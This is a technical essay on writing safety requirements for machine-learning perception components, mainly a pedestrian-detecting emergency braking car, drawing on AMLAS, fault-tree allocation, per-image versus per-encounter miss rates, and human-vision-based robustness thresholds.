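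Rules of the road have the same problem. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) quotes the Highway Code on overtaking, which says that the driver should move back to the left as soon as possible but must not "cut in". The rule gives no distance, and moving back sooner increases the risk of cutting in. People cope because driving lessons cover special cases at length, and the driving test checks whether learners interpret the rules in much the same way.

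Learners pick up largely unwritten knowledge in those lessons. For example, a driver may slow down when a ball rolls out between two parked cars, because a child may follow it. Nobody had to specify this when a person was driving. Abeywickrama and colleagues find the same in medicine, where experts have historically not codified how they read a scan, so the requirement for a diagnostic system is sometimes to agree with the experts. However, experts' readings vary, and the system may agree with them for the wrong reasons.

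Emergency braking has this problem too, even though a driver is still at the wheel. Rueß and Burton note that it has to react faster than a person can. The system therefore has to determine whether someone is about to step into the car's path, and the driver's override comes too late to correct a mistake.

### The semantic gap and where it comes from

Burton and colleagues bring several of these causes together under the name "semantic gap". It is the gap between intended and specified functionality, and it opens when people's implicit and ambiguous intentions are more diverse than the explicit specification. They trace it to three sources:

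- the complexity and unpredictability of the domain in which the system operates;
- the complexity and unpredictability of the system itself;
- the increasing transfer of decisions from people to the system.

The system's own complexity also leaves gaps in the specification, though it is easier to overlook than the open road, which belongs to the domain, or the driver's unwritten judgement, which belongs to the transfer of decisions. Burton and colleagues describe a network that gives an 83 per cent probability of a pedestrian in part of an image. In the next image, which looks the same to a person, it gives the same object a 26 per cent probability of being human and a 67 per cent probability of being a road sign. The braking car discards boxes below 0.5, so the pedestrian's box would be lost and the tracker would have to restart its count to three. The specification therefore has to state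 how steady the reports must be from image to image, as well as requiring the system to report every pedestrian. Engineers would be unlikely to think of that extra requirement before they knew how such networks behave.

Machine learning does not avoid the gap, even though it works without a written rule. Burton and colleagues write that there is "no free lunch". Engineers who skip specifying the intended behaviour face the same problem later, when they have to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention.

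Besides limiting the roads and weather the car drives in, developers can narrow the gap by giving the network a smaller task and adding other sensors and plausibility checks, but the car then needs more components and costs more.

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, explain how complexity leads to gaps in a specification. They call a system complex if some of its behaviour emerges from the interaction of its parts and nobody can predict it from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. Their example of emergence is the pedestrian, a concept that exists at a different level from the pixel values that make up an image. Complexity therefore limits what people can know in advance. They call this lack of knowledge uncertainty, and it can concern the environment, observations of it or the technical system.

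Safety is emergent too, according to *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf* (2025), a German work on the design of automated vehicles. An emergent property belongs to the whole system and cannot be traced directly to any single element. The braking car's detector therefore cannot be specified as "safe" on its own, because the danger of a missed detection depends on the tracker, the brakes and the driver.

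Burton and Herd show where uncertainty enters with a formula. Let M be the learned function, A(i) the assumptions about an input i and G(i, M(i)) the guarantee that the output has to satisfy. Ideally, G would hold whenever A does. Real networks make errors, so the requirement becomes

P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) ≥ AC,

which means that, among inputs that meet the assumptions, the guarantee must hold with at least the probability AC, the acceptance criterion. Every symbol hides a piece of specification work. Somebody has to describe the possible inputs and the assumptions, and those assumptions can expire. Somebody has to translate "avoid collisions" into measurable properties of the network, and some of the relevant weaknesses only become apparent in testing or on the road. People also have to agree on AC, although they may differ about how much risk is acceptable.

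The probability P is the easiest to forget. In an illustrative case, the detector meets its guarantee in 99.9 per cent of daytime encounters and 98 per cent of night-time encounters, and AC is 99.5 per cent. If one encounter in ten happens at night, the failure rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%,

and the detector passes. If three in ten happen at night, the failure rate is

0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.67%,

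and the same detector fails. A specification that gives the required percentage but not the mix of encounters is ambiguous, because both readings are reasonable and they lead to opposite verdicts. More test images would make the two percentages more precise, but would not tell the team how often its customers drive at night. Burton and Herd add that nobody can perfectly characterise the real distribution for something as complex as driving.

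### Ordinary software has gaps too

These gaps may not seem specific to machine learning. The IET's red-light rule, with its cases of broken signals and police officers, concerns a conventional system, and the thrust reversers at Warsaw contained no neural network. Engineers have built railways and airliners with incomplete specifications for decades, and rejecting every technology with such gaps would rule out most of engineering.

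The objection is right about the gaps. Rueß and Burton separate difficulties that come from the task from those that come from the technique, and much of the semantic gap comes from the task. A team that programmed a pedestrian detector by hand would face the same open-ended road environment and vague terms. The objection also counts against ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the standard assumes that a component's safety requirements are completely specified, and the red-light rule suggests that this assumption was optimistic even for ordinary programs.

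The IET replies that with a learned function, it may be hard to identify the missing case or to explain why the system behaved as it did. The function may have formed rules that do not correspond closely to how people think about the problem, and its outputs are probabilistic. If a conventional car ignores the police officer, an engineer can trace this to the red-light rule and add the missing exception. When the detector misses the pedestrian under the umbrella, engineers have no corresponding line of code to check. They might suspect the umbrella, the dusk, the coat or the combination of all three.

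Salay and Czarnecki roughly estimated the loss by assessing which of the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends still apply. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it.

| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

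The scores depend on two researchers' judgement of each method, but they suggest that a written specification makes nearly all of the testing possible again, even for a network that nobody can interpret. Most of the verification is still not possible.

Engineers can restore part of the traceability by hand. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, observe that safety cases for automated driving set requirements for the whole system, while proposals for learned components argue about the component's performance. They offer a template for the argument needed to connect the two. With such an argument, an assessor can see why a detector needs a certain miss rate, but not which learned rule produced a particular miss. So although learned functions are not alone in having incomplete specifications, their gaps are harder to find and to close one at a time.

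### When an incomplete specification is useful

Every specification leaves something out on purpose. A description of the braking logic, for example, omits the colour of the car because including it would make the description worse. Abeywickrama and colleagues distinguish this kind of abstraction from a failure to represent the system faithfully, and argue that the harm from such a failure depends on what the specification is for. A team that wants to explore a design can write a rough specification with little effort, analyse it and learn where it is ambiguous. The half-page version of a labelling guide serves this purpose well if ten annotators try it on a hundred difficult images and then compare the boxes they drew.

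An incomplete specification can make the result of a proof wrong. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the verification of an infusion pump, a device that delivers fluids or drugs to a patient. The analysis reported a false positive because the specification was incomplete, and the researchers had to replace the specification with a "much more complex" one to remove it. This took extra work, but the false positive at least drew attention to the gap. An incomplete specification can also produce a false negative, where the analysis misses a real problem and nobody has a reason to look again.

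A specification may also omit an assumption so obvious that no person would state it. In another of their cases, engineers specified that a warehouse robot must never hit a wall and used a program to construct a controller automatically. The program reported that no such controller exists, because nothing in the specification prevented the walls from moving and hitting the robot. The engineers had to add the assumption that walls don't move.

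The detector's specification should mark its gaps. Abeywickrama and colleagues point to partial models, in which the writer records which parts are complete and which are still open. An assessor learns more from a guide that lists "people partly inside vehicles" as undecided than from one that omits the subject.

### What effort can fix and what it cannot

Writers on this subject often begin by calling a complete specification very hard and end up calling it impossible. Burton and colleagues first describe a complete specification of an open context as very difficult, if not impossible, and later call it simply impossible for city driving. The difference matters when judging an incomplete specification, because a developer who left gaps to save effort has to justify them, while one who could not have filled them has a reasonable excuse.

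| Cause | What more effort can achieve | What remains at any budget |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Examples from more kinds of scene | Nobody can list every image |
| Pixels instead of people | Better learned definitions, checked against human judgement | No known rule defines "pedestrian" in pixels |
| Open environment | A fuller record of today's roads | Nobody can list what does not exist yet |
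| Ambiguous words | One agreed reading | Nothing, once somebody has noticed the ambiguity |
| Vague words | An agreed line, or a tolerated margin | The facts do not contain a line to discover |
| Unwritten judgement | Experts' recorded answers to many cases | Some cases have no answer until somebody decides |

The entry on pixels is the least certain. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that people's everyday categories need examples as well as rules, but this does not prove that no rule exists. A trained network with fixed weights gives exactly one output for each image, so the file of weights completely describes what the network does and is, in one sense, a complete specification. It is useless as a requirement because nobody can compare it with what the makers intended. Engineers lack a complete specification that they have good reason to believe matches that intention.

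With more effort, the engineers could have covered umbrellas at dusk in the specification, because umbrellas existed when they designed the car and a few weeks of recording would have supplied examples. They could not have covered a new type of vehicle invented five years after the car was sold, so the makers can only watch for such vehicles and update the specification.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, arrange safety specifications on a scale:

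- Level 0: there is no safety specification.
- Level 1: human judges rate the system by intuition and preference.
- Level 2: people write the specification in ordinary language, and a black-box AI system interprets it.
- Level 3: people write formal specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise.
- Level 4: the specification is written in logic at the top, with neural components that link human concepts to physical states.
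- Level 5: an AI system composes the specification from parts, and people audit every part.
- Level 6: people write formal specifications by hand for comprehensive safety properties, with substantial effort.
- Level 7: the specification covers everything that people might want, in all contexts.

The scale ranks approaches by how much safety each would give if it succeeded, so the levels are not evenly spaced in difficulty. The rule that the braking car commands full braking within a tenth of a second when two paths meet is at Level 3, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe such specifications as routine in controller design. One reason they give for Level 7 being so remote is that even "harm", the word on which a general safety specification would depend, is vague, and people dispute whether someone in a borderline case has been harmed.

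At Level 4, engineers could specify in logic that the detector must report every pedestrian within 30 metres, and use a neural network to define "pedestrian". This confines the grounding problem to that definition but does not solve it. If the network is the detector itself, every output is correct by definition, but if it is a different network, both may miss the same people.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider it more promising to specify the whole system. Engineers can formalise safety for an autonomous vehicle even when they cannot formalise correct object detection, because a collision can be defined by positions and speeds. They can state exactly how close the car may come to a person, but must then work out from that distance how late the detector may report someone and how often it may miss someone.

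## Deriving requirements for the learned function from hazards

To determine how often the pedestrian detector can be allowed to miss someone, engineers start from the hazard and work back to the network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) presents a method from the University of York that divides the work into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage contributes to a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and lists 34 pieces of evidence.

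The first three stages take a requirement from the hazard to the training data. For one hazard of the braking car, with illustrative figures, they produce this chain:

| Step | Result for the braking car |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car keeps moving towards a pedestrian without braking |
| System safety requirement | Missed pedestrians cause at most 10^-7 failures to brake per hour |
| Share for the learned component | The camera's miss rate is at most 10^-3 |
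| Performance requirement | The detector gives the tracker three correct boxes in a row while the car can still stop |
| Robustness requirement | The miss rate stays within 10^-3 in each listed kind of light, weather and posture |
| Data requirement | The data contain a stated number of encounters of each kind, from a camera mounted as on the car |

### From the hazard to the camera's share

AMLAS takes the system safety requirements as given. Its argument includes the explicit assumption that the safety engineers identified them correctly, so it cannot make up for a hazard they overlooked. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the acceptable level of risk can come from the record of an existing system, a standard, or people who know the setting well.

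In the first stage, engineers assign part of the system requirement to the learned component. The wording should not yet mention networks or metrics, because what the component must do for the car doesn't depend on how it is built. In one of the guidance's examples, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. "Close to" is vague and has to be defined before anyone labels images.

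The learned function's share of the burden depends on what else could prevent the accident. A conventional component that does the same job can reduce that share. A person can too, but Hawkins and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

Suppose the braking car's safety engineers allow missed pedestrians to cause at most 10^-7 failures to brake per hour, and have set aside separate allowances for faulty brakes and other causes. They expect 10^-2 encounters per hour, or one in a hundred hours, in which the driver has not braked for a pedestrian and the car could still stop in time. The permitted rate is then

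10^-7 failures per hour / 10^-2 encounters per hour = 10^-5 failures per encounter.

The driver's behaviour affects this calculation by changing the number of encounters. If drivers came to rely on the system and such encounters became twice as frequent, the permitted rate would fall to 5 × 10^-6, even with no change to the car.

A camera working alone would have to meet the 10^-5 itself. Suppose instead that the makers add a radar with conventional software, and the car brakes if either sensor reports a pedestrian. The car then fails to brake only if both miss:

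P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(radar misses, given that the camera misses)

If the radar misses 10^-2 of encounters, independently of the camera, the camera's miss rate can be at most 10^-5 / 10^-2 = 10^-3. If the radar misses 10^-1 of the encounters that the camera misses, that rate can be at most 10^-4.

In a million encounters, a camera with a miss rate of 10^-3 misses 1,000 pedestrians. If the radar's misses are independent of the camera's, it misses 10 of these, which uses up the whole allowance. If it misses one in ten of them, the car does not brake for 100 pedestrians, ten times the allowance. This could easily happen, for example if a parked van hides a child from both sensors in one encounter in 10,000. Separate tests of the two sensors would not reveal whether their misses are independent, since the radar's overall miss rate can be 10^-2 in both cases.

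Engineers who claim the easier target of 10^-3 therefore need evidence of how the radar performs when the camera fails. They also need to look for shared causes of failure, such as heavy spray or a tracker that handles the data from both sensors. Because the car brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, a false report from either one also makes it brake. Adding the radar therefore relaxes the camera's target for missed pedestrians but tightens its target for the second hazard, braking hard when no pedestrian is there.

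### Performance and robustness

In its second stage, AMLAS translates the safety requirements allocated to the component into terms that the network's developers can use. It requires at least two kinds of requirement. Performance requirements set measurable limits, for example that a bounding box may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole pedestrian. Robustness requirements specify the conditions under which that performance must hold, such as the range of lighting or of pedestrian postures.

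Both kinds of requirement must concern outputs that matter for the hazard. For instance, mistaking a 40 mph sign for a 30 mph sign is less dangerous than mistaking it for a 70 mph sign, but both mistakes lower accuracy by the same amount. The guidance gives an example requirement to detect any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, but does not derive the figure from a hazard.

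Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, a journal account of AMLAS, work through a detector for stop signs. They start from the number of missed signs that would be acceptable per 1,000 miles and the number of signs that a car meets in that distance. Taking account of the frame rate, the car's speed and its braking, they arrive at three requirements for the component:

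- It detects a stop sign on the planned path in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- It reports a sign that does not exist with a probability below 1 per cent per frame.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

For the network, they combine the three into a single metric, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that it finds. For a single class such as stop signs, the metric averages precision over all levels of recall, and a box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough.

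Combining the requirements loses information. Suppose every test image shows one stop sign within 80 metres. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the signs, never finds the rest and makes no false reports scores 0.90 and passes. It still violates the first requirement, which is to find 95 per cent. Paterson and colleagues do ask developers to justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies all three component requirements, but that justification would fail for this detector. Setting a separate limit for each requirement would avoid the problem.

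Engineers then validate the network's requirements against the safety requirements allocated to the component. Domain experts can review them, or the team can simulate a car whose detector only just meets them and check whether the car still hits anyone. Simulation is useful for the braking car because the simulated detector can make its permitted errors at the worst moments. If the simulation or a later analysis reveals a new kind of failure, engineers following AMLAS add it to the system's hazard analysis.

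### From whole encounters to single images

The hazard concerns a whole encounter, but a network processes one image at a time. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives per-image requirements from encounter-level ones for an aircraft emergency braking system. The system uses a camera to detect No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis, and alerts the crew when the aircraft approaches a prohibited area. Pai leaves out the automatic braking and treats the alert as a backup for pilots who are already looking for the signs.

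An aviation safety assessment sets a quantitative safety objective, an upper limit on the average probability of a harmful event. Losing the alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10^-3 per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, allots 4 × 10^-4 per flight to missed signs. Pai assumes two signs and four hours per flight and halves this to 2 × 10^-4 per taxi operation.

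An aircraft taxiing at the maximum speed of 15.4 metres per second needs about 66 metres to stop if the pilot takes three seconds to react and the aircraft then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the detector must work from 85 metres away, the system has about 1.2 seconds to decide, and the design provides only 12 images in that time.

Pai reduces the component to a row of 12 hits and misses, in which a conventional program confirms a sign if it counts enough hits in any order. Let n be the number of images, x the number of hits needed and p the probability of a miss in one image. The component fails once there are y = n − x + 1 misses. If the images are independent and p is the same for each, the probability of failure is

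P(fail) = Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = y to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n. With x = 6 and p = 0.1, the component fails at seven misses, with a probability of about 5 × 10^-5. This is below the objective, which it would reach at about p = 0.124.

Pai derives ten requirements from this. The first restates the objective for a whole taxi operation, and others require at least 6 hits for confirmation and a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image. Pai also proves that the probability of a wrong answer equals the network's generalisation error, its expected loss on new inputs, if the loss is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one. The limit on this error is 0.124, and the network must achieve a false negative rate of 0.1 or less in testing, which leaves a margin. Based on this margin, a first estimate is that the team needs about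 26,400 independent test images.

The derivation assumes that the camera works, that the data arrive intact and in order, and that the scene contains nothing that could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. Pai admits that leaving out false reports makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. The biggest assumption is that the network's results on successive images are independent. Pai concedes that they are not, because successive images of one sign resemble each other and the network always gives the same answer to the same image.

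Pai defends the formula on the grounds that it only sets the requirements, which engineers must then verify with real sequences of images. A system verified this way will meet the objective if the verification includes the first requirement. A supplier who demonstrates only the rate of 0.1 per image has not shown that the system meets the objective, because a network that always misses the same one sign in ten also achieves this rate but fails 500 times as often as the objective allows.

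The braking car needs a similar calculation, but its tracker requires three boxes in a row. At 60 km/h, a car that slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 20 metres to stop, and the braking decision takes up almost another 2 metres. A pedestrian whom the camera can see from 38 metres therefore gives the detector about one second, or 20 images, before braking comes too late. The table shows what a miss rate of 10 per cent per image means for the miss rate per encounter:

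| Pattern of misses | Images available | Miss rate per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Independent from image to image | 20 | about 1.1 × 10^-5 |
| Independent from image to image | 12 | about 1.5 × 10^-3 |
| One pedestrian in 500 missed in every image, the rest independent | 20 | about 2 × 10^-3 |
| One pedestrian in ten missed in every image, the rest always found | 20 | 10^-1 |

Only the first pattern meets the target of 10^-3. The second could arise when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car, leaving 0.6 seconds for detection. The third is more worrying, because one pedestrian in 500 whom the detector never detects would hardly change the result of a test that counts errors per image. The team can give developers a per-image error limit as a training target, but should decide whether to accept the detector based on its misses per encounter, including encounters that leave little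 time for detection.

### The argument that links car and detector

Pai's derivation covers one function in one situation. The Integration Safety Case for Perception, a template by Salay and colleagues for linking car and component, is more general. Its top claim limits the probability that, at a randomly chosen moment of driving, the car is in a crash caused by misperception. The argument divides this limit among hazardous misperception patterns, with a further share for crashes that fit none of them. Each pattern pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of errors that would make the car behave dangerously in it.

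For each pattern, the probability of a crash is the product of three factors:

P(crash) = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is how often the scenario occurs, the misperception rate is how often a listed sequence of errors occurs in that scenario, and the crash rate is how often such a sequence ends in a crash. Engineers must also show that the list includes every dangerous sequence. They then split the misperception rate by conditions that make perception harder without changing the manoeuvre, such as rain or crowding. A linking formula relates these error sequences to errors in single frames.

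The resulting metrics count only errors that matter for the hazard. When the vehicle approaches a stopped car, they count a failure to detect that car but not a failure to detect one across the street. After retraining the network, the team has to measure the frame errors again but can keep the structure of the argument.

Salay and colleagues demonstrate the argument on a detector that uses lidar (a laser scanner) at ten frames a second. The tracker loses a stopped car ahead after nine misses in a row, and in the worst case a 0.48-second interruption in braking, or five frames, leads to a collision. Fewer than 14 misses in a row are therefore harmless. The table shows the measured rates and the limits calculated from them, with an allowance for sampling error and up to 55 independent frames per approach.

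| Scenes | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Upper limit per frame | Upper limit for 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10^-5 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10^-3 |

Crowded scenes contribute almost nine-tenths of the combined limit, although they make up only about 3.5 per cent of the data and the detector did slightly better in them. This is because only 67 crowded frames were tested. Testing additional crowded frames would probably tighten the limit with less effort than improving the network would.

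The final limit for this pattern is 2.2 × 10^-7 per frame, not per hour. At ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, it amounts to about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in roughly 125 hours of driving. This is a cautious upper limit rather than a forecast. For example, it assumes that the car meets a stopped car at every intersection and that every sequence with 14 misses ends in a crash. However, it also assumes that frames are independent, which makes it less cautious. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it.

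### Averages that hide a dangerous subgroup

Splitting the misperception rate by condition can also expose people whom the detector serves badly. Suppose that wheelchair users after dark account for 2 per cent of the braking car's encounters, and the detector misses 4 per cent of them. It misses 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. The average is

0.02 × 0.04 + 0.98 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0009,

which is within the target of 10^-3. Yet the car is 400 times as likely to miss a wheelchair user after dark as anyone else. Even with a radar that independently misses one in a hundred, the car would fail to brake in 4 × 10^-4 of these encounters, 40 times the permitted rate.

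If the team listed these encounters as a separate condition, the safety case of Salay and colleagues would show the 4 per cent but still allow it. The argument weights each condition by how often it occurs, so a rare condition may have a very high miss rate as long as the total stays within its limit. The specification therefore needs a limit for each listed group as well as for the average. If every group meets 10^-3, the average does too, whatever the mix of encounters. However, these limits protect only people in the groups the team has listed.

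### Data requirements, and data that shape the requirements

AMLAS derives the data requirements from the performance and robustness requirements in its third stage. Hawkins and colleagues ask for four properties:

- Relevance: the data match the intended use. A detector for a car needs images from about the height of the car's camera, and aerial views don't help.
- Completeness: the data cover the variations named in the robustness requirements, such as sunlight, cloud and street lighting.
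- Accuracy: the labels are precise enough for the requirement. If the detector must place pedestrians within 50 cm, the guide has to say which point of the body counts, for example the one closest to the road.
- Balance: the data contain suitable numbers of each kind of case. A model for detecting acute kidney failure learned from patients of whom 93.6 per cent were male, although doctors would use it for women too.

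For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage. They require samples of every viable combination, up to 1,728 in all. They found too few samples with heavy rain and added synthetic ones, so the team must show that synthetic rain affects the network as real rain does.

When data are hard to get, a team may be tempted to change the requirement to fit the data they have. The stop-sign project required an equal number of samples for every road sign in the highway code. Some warning signs for particular animals were rare in the data, so the project merged them into one class and called the result balanced. This may be harmless if a driver should respond to all of these signs in the same way, but the project merged them because it lacked images, and it would still need a safety argument for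 doing so.

The case study by Salay and colleagues likewise takes its operational design domain from a public data set, recorded in and around Karlsruhe on clear summer days. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but the makers of a real car would have to decide where people will drive it and then collect the data, or else restrict the car to the conditions in the recordings. For the braking car, it would be a warning sign if the team changed a target from 10^-3 to 2 × 10^-3 in the week after a test measured 1.9 × 10^-3. An assessor can check for this if the team dates each target and records its derivation before measuring the detector.

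### What current methods leave open

Teams have used AMLAS in healthcare, automotive and aerospace projects, and it has informed industry guidance such as the car industry's ISO/PAS 8800. It sets out what a team has to show but gives less help with how. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey from York, finds that neither AMLAS nor SACE, its companion method for whole systems, explains in detail how to structure a safety requirement for a learned component, judge it, or trace it to the system's requirements. The survey also finds that much of the research on requirements for machine learning does not treat the component as part of a larger system.

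The survey also finds no agreed formal definition of robustness, so a requirement for a "robust" detector is vague until the writer lists the variations the detector must handle. Labels can also be inconsistent. In an experiment that Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with only 81 per cent of their own earlier labels. Paterson and colleagues themselves list as open questions how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds.

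In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to supply the missing detail for a car that keeps to the centre of its lane. They propose a sentence pattern with slots for the context, the condition, the metric and its limit, the number of inputs, the probability of failure and the confidence. In this pattern, a requirement for the braking car might read: "After dark, when a pedestrian is in the car's path and at least 20 images remain before braking comes too late, the longest run of correct boxes shall be at least three within those images, with a failure probability of at most 10^-3 per encounter, at 95 per cent confidence." The slot for the number of inputs requires the writer to decide how long an error may last.

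The study starts from the requirement that the probability of the car leaving its safe area be below 10^-8 per hour. It derives from this that the car's sideways error may not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, and finally that the network needs a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. A table links each requirement to the one above it and to the paragraph that justifies the link.

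The derivation is weak where it sets the required accuracy. A cautious model of how errors persist from frame to frame gave a minimum of 0.973, which Shahbeigi and colleagues lowered to 0.889 after considering other safeguards in the car and the results of offline validation. This raised the permitted error rate about fourfold, from 2.7 to 11.1 per cent, and they do not show how much of the increase each safeguard justifies. The safeguards may well be sufficient, but because measured results influenced the threshold, an assessor cannot tell whether the requirement was set to fit the network's performance. Full derivations are to follow in later work.

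Another of the study's requirements limits the mean squared error of the detected lane positions to 0.66 metres, but a squared error has to be in square metres. If a developer reads the limit as 0.66 square metres, it allows a typical error of up to √0.66 ≈ 0.81 metres, which is more than the car can tolerate for long.

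## Stating what the function must do

A limit on the miss rate is useful only if someone has decided what counts as a miss. The braking car's team therefore also needs a positive specification, which states what the detector must do or which behaviour is certainly acceptable. The team cannot write this specification as a rule about pixels because of the grounding problem, but it can take the right answers from what people can see, from examples people have labelled, or from another algorithm or model.

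### What people can still see

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a change to an image should not affect the machine's decision if it does not affect a person's.

To turn this into a requirement, they need a scale for the size of the change. The settings of an image editor won't do, because brightening a dark photograph makes a car easier to see, while brightening a pale one makes it harder. They use two existing measures of image quality instead. VSNR is infinite when people cannot see the change at all. VIF estimates how much visual information survives, with 1 for no loss and more than 1 for an improvement. For an original image x and a changed version x′, the visual change is

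Δv(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1, and otherwise 1 − VIF(x, x′).

Correctness preservation means that the network performs at least as well on the changed images as on the originals, as long as people tolerate the change:

m(f, g, P_c) ≥ m(f, g, P_X)

Here f is the network, g gives the correct labels and m is a measure of performance, such as accuracy. P_X is the distribution of original images, and P_c is the distribution of changed images with Δv ≤ t_c, where t_c is the largest change that does not reduce people's accuracy.

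Prediction preservation means that the network keeps its answers, whether they were right or wrong:

s(f, P_p) ≥ s(f, P_ε)

In this formula, s is the share of image pairs for which the network gives the same answer to the original and the changed version. P_p contains the pairs with Δv ≤ t_p, the range in which people's answers stay the same, and P_ε contains pairs that barely differ. A team can check this requirement without labels.

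Hu and colleagues illustrate both requirements with ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on three photographs and six brightened or darkened versions of them. The network classifies a third of the originals and a third of the changed images correctly, so it preserves correctness. Its prediction stays the same for all three slightly changed images but for only five of the six changed images overall, so it does not preserve predictions. Because a network that is wrong two times out of three can still preserve correctness, that requirement also needs an absolute limit, such as the one the braking team derived from the hazard.

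To choose realistic changes, Hu and colleagues took 50 image transformations from two public collections and compared them with a checklist of hazards in computer vision. Forty-five transformations matched a hazard on the list, and 31 of those could vary continuously. They kept one for each checklist entry, which left eight.

About 2,000 people then took part in an online experiment. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of visual noise, and the participant had to choose between "car" and "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. With 1,000 pairs of images for each transformation and five answers to each image, this gave 80,000 answers, half of them about originals. The researchers sorted the pairs by visual change, smoothed the results, and looked for the point at which people did worse than on the originals. These are the thresholds for photographs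 from ImageNet, a large public collection:

| Transformation | Accuracy holds up to t_c | Answers stay the same up to t_p |
|---|---|---|
| Colour channels (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The figures are less exact than they look. For brightness, the paper's running text has 0.8 and 0.86 instead. The statistical rule also has two readings. Hu and colleagues describe the threshold as the point where performance drops significantly, but their written procedure stops at the first interval in which the probability of a drop reaches 5 per cent. A smaller experiment makes the requirement for the machine stricter under the first reading, because a real drop is harder to detect, but laxer under the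 second. Anyone who copies the method should state which rule applies.

The thresholds also don't carry over to other images. For frost, t_c fell from 0.84 to 0.61 when the researchers used CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images. The braking team would have to run its own experiment, with pedestrians and with images from its own camera.

None of the 13 trained networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements at 95 per cent confidence. They attribute this to training data that did not cover the range people tolerate, but the size of the test also matters. To pass, a network's fall in accuracy plus 1.645 standard deviations must be zero or less. With Gaussian noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. Given that spread, it could have passed only by scoring a full percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the clean ones,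 which was impossible because it already classified 99.5 per cent of the clean ones correctly. A team that adopts the requirement should first work out how many images a good detector needs to pass.

Comparing the networks is more informative than checking whether each one met its requirement. Under JPEG compression, one network ranked second of seven both for accuracy on an established benchmark and for correctness preservation. However, it kept only 93.7 per cent of its answers, below the required 99.9 per cent, and ranked last for prediction preservation. In the braking car, a detector this unstable could repeatedly break the tracker's run of three boxes. A later study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested 14 kinds of image corruption over the whole range from the intact image to one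 with nothing left to see. It found a larger gap between networks and people than earlier benchmarks had revealed.

### Whether human ability is the right bar

Automatic emergency braking acts when the driver has not braked. Sometimes the driver was looking at a phone, and anyone watching the road would have seen the pedestrian. A requirement based on human sight works well for these encounters. In others, the driver was watching but could not make out a person in a dark coat between two street lamps. The requirement does not cover these encounters, because it applies only to images in which people can recognise a pedestrian, yet this is where the system could do the most good. The limit derived from the hazard applies to both kinds of encounter, so human ability can set a minimum for the detector but cannot replace that limit.

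Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, defends the human standard on more general grounds. He argues that nobody can write a usable specification that picks out all images with stop signs and no others, so what people do in practice has to count as correct. The specification then has to describe how closely the machine must match them. It includes measures such as recall and precision, their acceptable values, and the context in which people will use the output. The acceptable values can come from the experts who create the reference labels. Comparing each expert's labels with the agreed labels gives that expert's recall and precision, and the averages across experts are the "humanly achievable" values.

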